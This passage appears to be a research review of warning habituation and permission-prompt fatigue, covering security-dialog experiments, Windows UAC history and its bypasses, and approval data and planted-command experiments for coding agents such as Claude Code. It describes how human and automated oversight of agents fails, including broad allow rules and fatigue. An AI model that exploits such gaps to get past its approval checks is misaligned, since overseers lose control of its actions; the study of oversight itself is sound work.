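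Swiping helped again, and after 20 dialogs it more than doubled the share of people who responded, but its apparent resistance to habituation did not reappear. Busse and colleagues could not confidently explain the differences. They suggested that the online workers who take part in such studies had changed over the years, perhaps because many now had more experience of research tasks. People also took longer to swipe than in the original study, even after practice.

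Busse and colleagues then ran a larger version, with 1,236 people, to test whether the risk of losing money would make people less careless. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, but were told they would lose the whole bonus if they accepted an unknown message. Their rate of careless choices was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller payment, and 14 points lower with the larger one, than that of people who had no bonus. In this version, swiping also offset nearly all the harm from 20 repetitions.

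That such small sums had an effect suggests that some of the inattention in earlier studies came from a lack of consequences. People who seem to have stopped noticing a dialog may still be able to examine it when they could lose something by making a mistake. The bonus is a crude substitute for a real attack, though, because participants learned of their loss immediately, whereas someone who installs malware may not find out for months, if ever.

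### Routine messages and interrupted tasks

People can also ignore a warning they have never seen before if it looks like something familiar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested consent dialogs in a field experiment with users of an online anonymity tool. According to Busse and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a typical software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of accepting such agreements had taught people to respond automatically, and that this habit carried over to more important decisions about safety and privacy. This was an inference, because they had not controlled how many agreements their participants had seen.

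Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested the idea in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) by controlling what people saw before a security message. They asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue". At some point, one of four security messages appeared instead of the score. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes, and half after their fifteenth.

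The effect was largest for a request for the user's location, which closely resembled the score box. About 25% of people approved it when it came first, compared with about 46% after 14 score boxes. Approval of a request to install a browser extension, which also looked similar, rose from about 25% to 39%, although the evidence for that increase was weaker. There was no clear change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with embedded code.

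Tiredness could have produced the same result, so the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. People responded to the duck no faster after 15 pictures than after one, which suggests they were not just clicking faster at everything. The researchers still could not rule out that people had become absorbed in the sorting or had learned where to click. Either might make a familiar-looking box easier to dismiss without affecting how people respond to a duck.

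Timing also affects whether people heed a new message. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 24 people and found that activity in response to a security message was much lower when the message interrupted another task. The larger the drop, the more likely people were to disregard the message. When the message came immediately after the task, activity in a brain region important for memory was about as high as when people had nothing else to do. In a separate online experiment, people were less likely to disregard a browser message that appeared at a natural pause.

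Software can delay a message only if the decision can wait. A browser can hold back a reminder to remove unwanted software until a video ends, but it has to show a malware warning before it loads the page. An agent also has to ask before it deletes a file, although it may be able to do other work first.

### Reasons people gave for real decisions

Right after people responded to a real browser warning, Reeder and colleagues asked them for their reasons, and the answers varied with the situation. The laboratory studies might instead lead one to expect that most people who override a warning have stopped noticing it.

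This result is good evidence that people often make some judgment about the site. It fits the browsing records of Almuhimedi and colleagues, in which people overrode the same malware warning almost twice as often on sites they had visited before. Habituation alone would not produce that difference, because the warning looked the same on both kinds of site. People who misjudge a site have still looked at the warning, so the warning needs a better explanation rather than a brighter color.

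The survey is weaker evidence against habituation, because people may not know that they paid little attention. "I trust this site" could describe a decision made before the click or an explanation thought up after it. In an older laboratory study of download warnings (Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 2012), 81% of participants ignored the warning. Vance and colleagues recount that more than half of those participants later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. That answer is also ambiguous, because daily exposure can dull people's attention or teach them that warnings are usually wrong.

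The frequency of warnings may explain much of the apparent conflict. Chrome was already remembering overrides for a week when Reeder and colleagues published their survey, and even before that change, most of its users had seen at most one SSL warning a month. The laboratory studies showed people dozens of dialogs within minutes, and even the app-store test showed them about five a day. Attention partly recovers after a day without warnings, so much of the habituation probably wears off within a month. If so, both sets of results could be right, and habituation would be a minor problem for a rare browser warning but a serious one for a message that appears many times a day.

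### Three explanations of a fast click

When Chrome users overrode SSL warnings, they did so within 1.7 seconds about half the time, and Akhawe and Felt took this speed as a sign of fatigue. At least three things could produce such a fast click, and speed alone cannot distinguish them. Users may no longer take in the message. They may have learned, correctly, that nearly all such messages are false alarms. Or they may be in a hurry and would have read the same message at a quieter moment.

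The clearest sign of lost attention is that people miss information they had a reason to want. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues offered people a chance to finish early, most of those with an ordinary dialog clicked past it. The researchers also showed people a fake Silverlight update and later asked them who the publisher was. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious version from an ordinary dialog, 44 did not identify "Miicr0s0ft". Among those who had to retype the name, 31 still installed it, but only 8 of them failed to identify the publisher, so retyping removed most of the uninformed installations. The other 23 had apparently noticed the strange name and installed the update anyway. During pilot tests, people who did this often explained that their antivirus software would protect them, a false belief that retyping the name could not correct.

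Repetition usually dulls attention and also teaches people, correctly, that most alarms are false, so the two effects are hard to separate. The Batman experiment by Vance and colleagues comes closest to separating them. Participants saw the security message only once, so they could not learn during the experiment that it was a false alarm. Their higher approval rate after a series of similar-looking score boxes therefore suggests that they were paying less attention. But they could also have learned that small boxes in that part of the screen were harmless and applied that rule to the new message.

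Both groups in the three-week app-store test had the same experience of ignoring warnings without harm and the same extra work if they refused an app. The 21-point difference at the end therefore probably came from the changing appearance, most likely through its effect on attention. The remaining 11-point decline among students with changing screens could have come from disbelief, haste or habituation to the changes.

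The best evidence that haste makes people ignore messages comes from Jenkins and colleagues, who compared the same kind of message at busy and quiet moments. A person who ignores a message in the middle of a task but heeds it afterward has not become permanently blind to it or decided that it is always false. The bonus experiment is less useful here because a financial penalty could work by getting people to pay attention, slow down or reconsider what a mistake would cost.

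None of these experiments varied the appearance, accuracy and timing of a message together. They show that lost attention and interruptions both matter, but not how much each contributes to an ordinary fast click. It is also unclear how much each contributed in later experiments, where people caught fewer dangerous agent actions as a session went on.

The explanations call for different remedies. If users stop noticing a message, designers have reason to vary its appearance, distinguish it from routine notices, show it less often or require users to engage with the important text. If users are rushing, designers have reason to move the message to a natural pause or let users answer later. Neither approach does much for a person who has correctly learned that the alarm is almost always false. If one message in 1,000 is a real threat and each takes five seconds to read, that person must spend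 about 83 minutes reading to catch it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the threat would do and whether the person would recognize it. Removing false alarms would reduce the reading time, unlike making the messages more eye-catching.

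## How operating systems and browsers cut their own prompts

Windows Vista, released in late 2006, introduced User Account Control (UAC), which prompts for approval before a program makes a change that affects the whole computer, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Customers complained about the prompts, and Microsoft removed many of the false alarms in Windows 7. Google later cut some permission requests in Android and Chrome.

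### What Microsoft knew about the Vista prompts

Before Vista, most people used Windows with administrator rights, which let every program they ran change any part of the system. Developers came to rely on those rights even when their programs didn't need them. Under Vista's User Account Control (UAC), an administrator's programs start with limited rights. When one needs more, Windows dims the screen and asks the user to approve.

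In 2008, Fathi, then in charge of core Windows development, published Microsoft's usage data in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions (a session ran from logon to logoff, or 24 hours at most). After the first major update, the figure was 33%. The number of different applications and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149, mainly because developers had rewritten their software to work without administrator rights. Part of the drop in sessions with prompts came from people installing fewer programs as a computer gets older. Windows itself still produced about 40% of the prompts.

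Users approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, although most of the requests were probably legitimate. A laboratory study gave him better grounds for concern. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. That figure was 83% with new designs that showed where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher. Fathi does not give the number of participants, and the new designs might have become less effective as people saw them repeatedly.

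### Two ways to remove a Windows prompt

Windows 7, released in 2009, eliminated some prompts by no longer requiring administrator rights for certain tasks. Russinovich gives an earlier example in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*. Windows XP required those rights even to view the time zone, because it did not separate the time zone from the security-sensitive clock. Vista let anyone change the time zone but still restricted the clock. Windows 7 also dropped the requirement for tasks such as viewing the firewall settings and installing optional updates.

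Microsoft removed other prompts through automatic elevation, in which Windows gives some of its own components administrator rights without asking. A component generally had to carry the Windows digital signature, sit in a folder that ordinary programs could not modify, and be marked as eligible. Task Manager qualified, for example, while another company's installer still caused a prompt.

Vista had in effect offered a choice between all prompts and none. Windows 7 replaced this with a slider that had four positions:

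- Always notify, as in Vista
- Notify only when programs try to make changes, which became the default
- The same, but without dimming the screen
- Never notify

By default, User Account Control (UAC) in Windows 7 did not prompt users when they changed Windows settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* argued that people could then concentrate on the remaining prompts. A Microsoft executive promised 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

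Since the Vista beta, users had also been asking for a way to choose programs that could skip the prompt, like the "don't ask again" option in today's coding agents. Microsoft refused. Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explained that developers would have their installers add their programs to the list. An installer already has administrator rights, so one approval would have stopped all later prompts, and the developer would have had no reason to fix the program.

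### The test behind the weaker default

Microsoft tested the new default before choosing it. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a comparison in which half of a group of ordinary users ran an early version of Windows 7 with the new setting and half ran it with "always notify". People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw that many in about 1 session in 24 with the new setting and 1 in 6.7 with "always notify". Microsoft also counted how often its security software removed malware and found no meaningful difference between the groups.

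The test was much better at measuring irritation than protection. It could count only the malware that Microsoft's software recognized, and attackers had little reason to exploit automatic elevation in a version of Windows that hardly anyone used. DeVaan did not report the size of the groups. He said Microsoft would check the results in the much larger public beta.

According to eWeek, the bloggers Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng published code that got around UAC in that beta. Windows treated the slider as an ordinary setting, so under the new default a program could send fake keystrokes to the settings panel and turn off all later prompts without triggering one. DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, because malware would already have to be running on the computer. He also said that UAC was not a security boundary, Microsoft's term for a barrier that it commits to fixing whenever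 someone finds a way through.

Many readers who commented on his post accepted the new default and asked for just one extra prompt, when anything tried to change the slider. Zheng's blog post *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (istartedsomething, 2009) recounts that Microsoft gave way a few hours after insisting the behavior was "by design". Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* compared the new prompt to entering an old password before choosing a new one. The prompt barely inconvenienced users, because most people change the setting once or never, and it protected all the other prompts.

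Microsoft kept automatic elevation. Russinovich acknowledged that malware could gain administrator rights without a prompt by inserting its code into a trusted Windows component. He nevertheless considered the new default as secure against malware as Vista's, because malware could also hijack an approval the user had meant for something else. His argument depends on how often a prompt would have stopped an attack, which Microsoft had not measured.

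### The attempt to bring the prompts back

Microsoft's security engineers later judged the 2009 changes harshly. Microsoft's history of the Windows user model describes how attackers made trusted programs such as File Explorer carry out privileged operations without a prompt. It cites records of more than 40 kinds of malware and at least seven identified hacking groups that bypassed UAC. In the second part, *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a member of the team posting as spoofy (2025) calls automatic elevation "a huge hole in the Windows security model".

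These records show that attackers exploited UAC's weaknesses, but not how many attacks the missing prompts would have prevented. Users had approved about nine prompts in ten, and some victims would presumably have approved the malicious ones too. Several of the techniques relied on a weakness already present in Vista, where a user's ordinary and privileged programs shared files and settings. The engineers were also making the case for a replacement.

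That replacement, Administrator Protection, runs privileged tasks in a separate hidden account and discards the rights afterward. It removes nearly all automatic elevation, so users have to approve administrator actions again, with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN if the settings require it. The security team tested it against 79 known ways around UAC and found that it fully or partly blocked all but one. The team expected more prompts than in current Windows but far fewer than in Vista, because Microsoft had been removing unnecessary ones since then.

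Putting the prompts back has been slow. In May 2025, Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) said the company wanted to make administrator protection the default "very soon". Microsoft included it in an update that October, then withdrew it, later citing a reliability problem. Microsoft began restoring it for testers in March 2026, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists it as available but off by default, so Windows 11 users who don't turn it on still have automatic elevation.

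Compatibility is one obstacle. Microsoft does not support running its own programming tool, Visual Studio, with administrator rights under the new feature. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* also advises against enabling the feature on computers that need the built-in Linux system, which many developers use.

### Android permissions at installation and at the time of use

Until 2015, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and studied 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The lists were of little help to most users, though a minority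 noticed and understood them.

Android 6.0, released in October 2015, replaced the list of permissions shown at installation with separate requests in apps that developers had updated to support them. An app might ask for camera access when the user first tries to take a photo, and a user who refuses can usually keep using the rest of the app. Android asks only about the more sensitive permissions and grants others, such as internet access, automatically.

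The new requests connect each permission to something the user is doing, but people no longer have to look at an app's full list of permissions before they install it. A single approval can also cover later uses they did not have in mind. The 2012 study is good evidence against the old list, but it came too early to test whether people make better decisions with the new requests.

Android 11, released in 2020, withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that the user has not opened for several months. Google later extended this to phones running versions back to Android 6.0. The user does not have to decide anything, and an app that needs a permission again has to request it. The main drawback is that an app that works in the background can lose permissions it still needs because the user rarely opens it, although the user can exempt it.

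### Chrome's quieter notification requests

Websites need permission to send notifications through the browser, and many ask as soon as a visitor arrives. In February 2020, Chrome introduced a quieter request that appears in the address bar instead of in a box over the page. If the user overlooks it, the site doesn't get permission. Google applied the quieter request automatically to people who usually refused notifications and to sites whose requests few people accepted.

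In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would also withdraw notification permission from sites that send many notifications to people who seldom respond. According to the company, users interacted with fewer than 1% of all notifications, and in tests, withdrawing permissions barely changed the total number of clicks. Clicks are an incomplete measure of value, since someone can read a storm alert without clicking. Chrome tells users when it has withdrawn a permission, and they can restore it.

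### Fewer warnings before a new default

Chrome added a prompt for most users that appears before it opens an unencrypted site, but Google first removed most of the occasions for showing it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted connections rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then leveled off. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that while much of the web was still unencrypted, the "Not Secure" label was the strongest warning Chrome could give without disrupting browsing.

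Even in 2025, a prompt before every unencrypted page would have interrupted people about once every 50 page loads. Google therefore decided not to repeat the prompt for sites a user visits regularly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that after a user approves a site, Chrome asks again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and urged them to switch to encrypted connections.

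The default also exempts private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. These accounted for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic, and excluding them raised the encrypted share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Their owners often cannot easily get a certificate that browsers trust, so the problem behind a warning would have been hard to fix.

Both exceptions reduce protection somewhat. An attacker on the same local network can still interfere with a connection to a private address, a risk that Thompson and colleagues acknowledged and considered smaller than the risk on public sites. Under the rule about repeated visits, someone who approves a site at home and opens it the next day on a café's network gets no second message, even though an attacker may be more likely to be on that network.

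In Google's trial, 95% of users saw fewer than three messages a week. In early figures from the full release, nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google could therefore predict quite well how often the messages would interrupt users. Neither set of figures measures how many attacks the messages prevented or how many the exceptions let through.

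### False alarms and lost protection

Removing a prompt only removes a false alarm if the action behind it was harmless, or if the program no longer needs the power that made it dangerous. It reduces protection if the dangerous action can still happen and nothing else prevents it. When developers rewrote Vista programs to run without administrator rights, the prompts disappeared without reducing protection. Microsoft could be fairly sure of this at the time, because a program running without those rights cannot misuse them.

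Nearly all the prompts that automatic elevation removed were false alarms, because people who open Task Manager usually intend to. But trusted components still received administrator rights, so an attacker who could imitate or take over one got those rights without a prompt. Averages over ordinary users could not reveal this gap, because almost none of them encounter it, while a few attackers can exploit it deliberately. Before Windows 7 went on sale, Rivera and Zheng found one such gap by looking for it, and Microsoft knew of others and accepted them.

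The default when a user doesn't answer also matters. If a Chrome user ignores a quiet notification request, the site gets no permission, and an Android app that loses an unused permission has less access than before. When these defaults are wrong, they mostly cause inconvenience, which users notice and can correct. Automatic elevation granted privileges by default, and victims might never find out that this had been a mistake.

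None of these histories can show how much harm a change to prompts caused or prevented. Microsoft and Google changed other defenses during the same years, chose which figures to publish, and mostly measured interruptions, approvals and clicks. Microsoft's comparison of two groups came closest to an experiment on security, but it ended before attackers had adapted to the new default.

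## Usage records from deployed agents

Windows Vista users approved about nine in ten prompts, and Claude Code users approve an even larger share. Anthropic reported 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, when it announced that automated review would become the default. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that people may keep approving because they need to get on with their work. Rejections have fallen from 7% to 3% since March, but this change is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it counted the same kinds of prompts and users both times.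 People may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 970 of the requests are harmless and 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. So does one who denies 30 requests at random, and so does one who never notices danger but denies 30 harmless commands out of personal preference. Their catch rates, the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that each one blocks, are 100%, 3% on average, and 0%.

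| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Dangerous requests approved | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Denies at random | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Denies only harmless commands | 940 of 970 | 30 of 30 | 97% | 0% |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, identifies the same problem in that field, where a list of accepted and rejected results cannot show whether the reviewer actually examined them.

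An approval rate is more informative when combined with an estimate of how many requests are dangerous. Someone who rejects 3 of every 100 requests can catch at most 3 dangerous ones. If 10 of the 100 were dangerous, that person approved at least 7 of them. If only 1 was dangerous, the person may or may not have caught it.

The true share is probably small. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, but Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions they constructed as a test. A reviewer can therefore approve almost all real requests and still catch most overreaching actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents, were irreversible.

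Neither figure measures the share of dangerous requests in Claude Code. OpenAI's reviewer may have approved some dangerous requests, and a reversible action can still do harm. But if fewer than 1 request in 100 is dangerous, at least two-thirds of the requests that users reject must be harmless. Users may have rejected those because, for example, they wanted a different command or changed their minds about the task.

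Researchers can't measure how often people catch dangerous requests unless they know which requests were dangerous. The 97% figure is therefore weaker evidence of inattention than the experiment Anthropic published alongside it, in which paid testers saw a planted dangerous command.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to say no. Anthropic also takes this as evidence that they examine plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them many more things to object to.

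A user who objects to 3% of an agent's steps, whether they appear one at a time or together in a plan, would approve 97% of single commands. If one objection were enough to reject a plan, that user would approve only 0.97^16, or about 61%, of plans with 16 independent steps and reject the other 39%. Steps in real plans are not independent, and people often let small flaws pass, but the example shows that users could produce both of Anthropic's figures while paying equal attention to single commands and plans.

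Plans also cover the decisions that users tend to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A user who leaves the choice of commands to the agent has little reason to reject one, and may have no opinion about whether it is the right one.

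Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one, and it causes little disruption because the work has not started, whereas denying a command holds up a task already under way. Users see the plan at a natural pause, when people pay more attention to messages, as Jenkins and colleagues found with security warnings. But reading a plan closely may not prevent a dangerous command later, because the plan may not include it. Each user prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

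### Allow rules and bypass mode

Settings are more direct evidence of what users want, because people had to choose them. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode

The 62% includes people who chose "don't ask again" a single time, for `npm test`, as well as people who always work in bypass mode. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Neither figure measures the share of people who usually work without prompts.

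Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers nearly equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone with a rule had an extremely broad one, or only of users who had created a rule, in which case about 24% of all active users had one that broad.

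Figures for individual rules are lower in an outside sample. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects.

| Standing permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find`, which searches for files but can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl`, which downloads or uploads data | 21.3% |
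| Uploading code with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Any Python script | 14.5% |
| Any Node script | 14.4% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. The sample is unusual because developers normally keep these files out of shared projects, and those who publish them may be less careful or less experienced. Some of the projects may also have been experiments in which a mistake would do little harm.

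Users do not always choose broad rules deliberately. According to UpGuard, the rule that Claude Code offered to save could cover a command with any arguments. A user tired of approving one script might accept a rule for every Python script. Allowing every `find` command is a particularly easy mistake, since the name suggests that it only searches.

Allow rules and bypass mode also change what the approval rate measures. Once someone permanently allows `npm test`, approvals of that command disappear from the count, and the remaining requests are more likely to be unfamiliar. People in bypass mode hardly contribute to the count. The 97% therefore covers the requests that users had not already arranged to skip.

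### Broad permissions inside OpenAI

OpenAI saw some of the same behavior among its own staff, such as setting rules that allow all Python commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many users switched to Full Access, Codex's bypass mode. OpenAI's account is good evidence that AI lab staff also grant overly broad permissions, but it cannot show how common this was.

Many OpenAI employees adopted Auto-review, a less drastic alternative, when the company offered it. By the end of April 2026, sessions using Auto-review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside the company. This measure gives extra weight to long tasks, which approval requests disrupt most.

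OpenAI also kept its employees from choosing Full Access. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that staff cannot override and that permit only sandboxed modes. The company combines these settings with narrow allow rules, such as one that lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking for approval but does not cover every command in GitHub's command-line program.

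Demand for fewer prompts probably extends well beyond the labs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who approves every action for three agents has to keep switching between tasks, and may have forgotten what one agent was doing by the time its next prompt appears.

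### Automatic approval and interruptions

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found signs of this in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Users also interrupted more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

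Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they oversee agents rather than stop overseeing them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both describe the same increase of four percentage points, which nearly doubles the interruption rate, though experienced users still do not interrupt about 91% of turns.

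The increase could have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered newcomers toward approving each action. Objections also appear differently in the data depending on the type of session, because a newcomer who dislikes a command can deny the prompt, while someone working without prompts has to interrupt the agent.

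Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. The overall curves do not show whether a typical user would change the same way with more experience.

Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons. Interrupting can save a long task going in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react.

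People who intervene less often are not necessarily being less careful. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct.

Independent records show a similar mix of delegation and correction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They were much more likely to object after the agent had finished. About 46% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and the share was about the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

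These users' objections did not make the code safe. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, an automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it, though the projects may have differed in other ways. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, offers one explanation. Its participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect.

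### Reviews of agent-written code

Code review makes it possible to follow the same people over time. A developer or an agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, requests changes or only comments. Reviewers see finished work and can take hours over it, unlike people answering a permission prompt in the middle of a job. But both tasks require people to judge an agent's output repeatedly, usually with no immediate consequence if they miss something.

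*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests in public projects. These reviewers produced 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had with agent code at the time.

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
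|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and their total length by 28%. Comparing the ten groups may exaggerate the change in approvals if the most active reviewers dominate the last group. In a more cautious comparison, between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

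Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects to check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent changes and 37.8% of human ones. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agent changes. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code to compare the two rates for each reviewer, so the comparison covers only groups of reviewers.

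Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agent code deserved more trust, they may have approved more because their workload was growing, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly.

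In that argument, comments measure reviewers' effort, but the number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to find. If the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. The companies behind the agents released updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the agents' work had become easier to review, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes.

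Other results fit habituation somewhat better. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by a similar amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex, so an improvement in just one of them cannot explain the trend. The median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. But that interval includes the time a change spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of reading time.

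Broader records do not show human review of agent code disappearing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. Agent pull requests were still accepted faster than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

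The type of human involvement may be changing, rather than the amount. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people participated about as much in agent changes as in human changes within the same projects, but with agent changes they did more telling an agent what to do next and less commenting on the code themselves. Other agents wrote most of the review comments.

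## Controlled experiments on people approving agent actions

Experimenters plant dangerous requests to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic published the largest such experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing Claude Code's new default.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

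The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many testers, the margin of error for the human catch rate is about two percentage points in either direction.

Testers caught about 17% of commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who approved everything quickly, or they may have had longer tasks and been impatient to finish. It is less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize, since auto mode would then probably have missed more of them too.

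Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failures. About five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. If testers had kept up their early catch rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of those who approved must have had some other reason, such as an old habit of not reading prompts, difficulty understanding the command, or a belief that it didn't matter.

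A tester who approves a destructive command in a disposable environment loses nothing and may reasonably assume that the organizers have made it safe. Busse and colleagues found that a bonus of at most 50 cents made people noticeably less careless with security dialogs, so developers with their own files at risk might catch more destructive commands. But people often try harder when they know that someone is evaluating them, and ordinary users aren't being evaluated.

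Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode and was promoting auto mode as a way to get more work done. Having an outside vendor record the decisions reduces the risk of biased counting. The choice of commands matters more, and the post neither lists them nor says who selected them. The test would favor auto mode if it used the kinds of commands that auto mode was designed to block. The post also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. A modest bias could not reverse a 75-point gap, but it could exaggerate it.

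### What human review added to automated review

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers caught 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers caught 143 commands in all, so auto mode must also have blocked 137 of those. By subtraction, the remaining 110 commands got past both.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught | 137 | 6 | 143 |
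| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone and 76 points more than human review alone.

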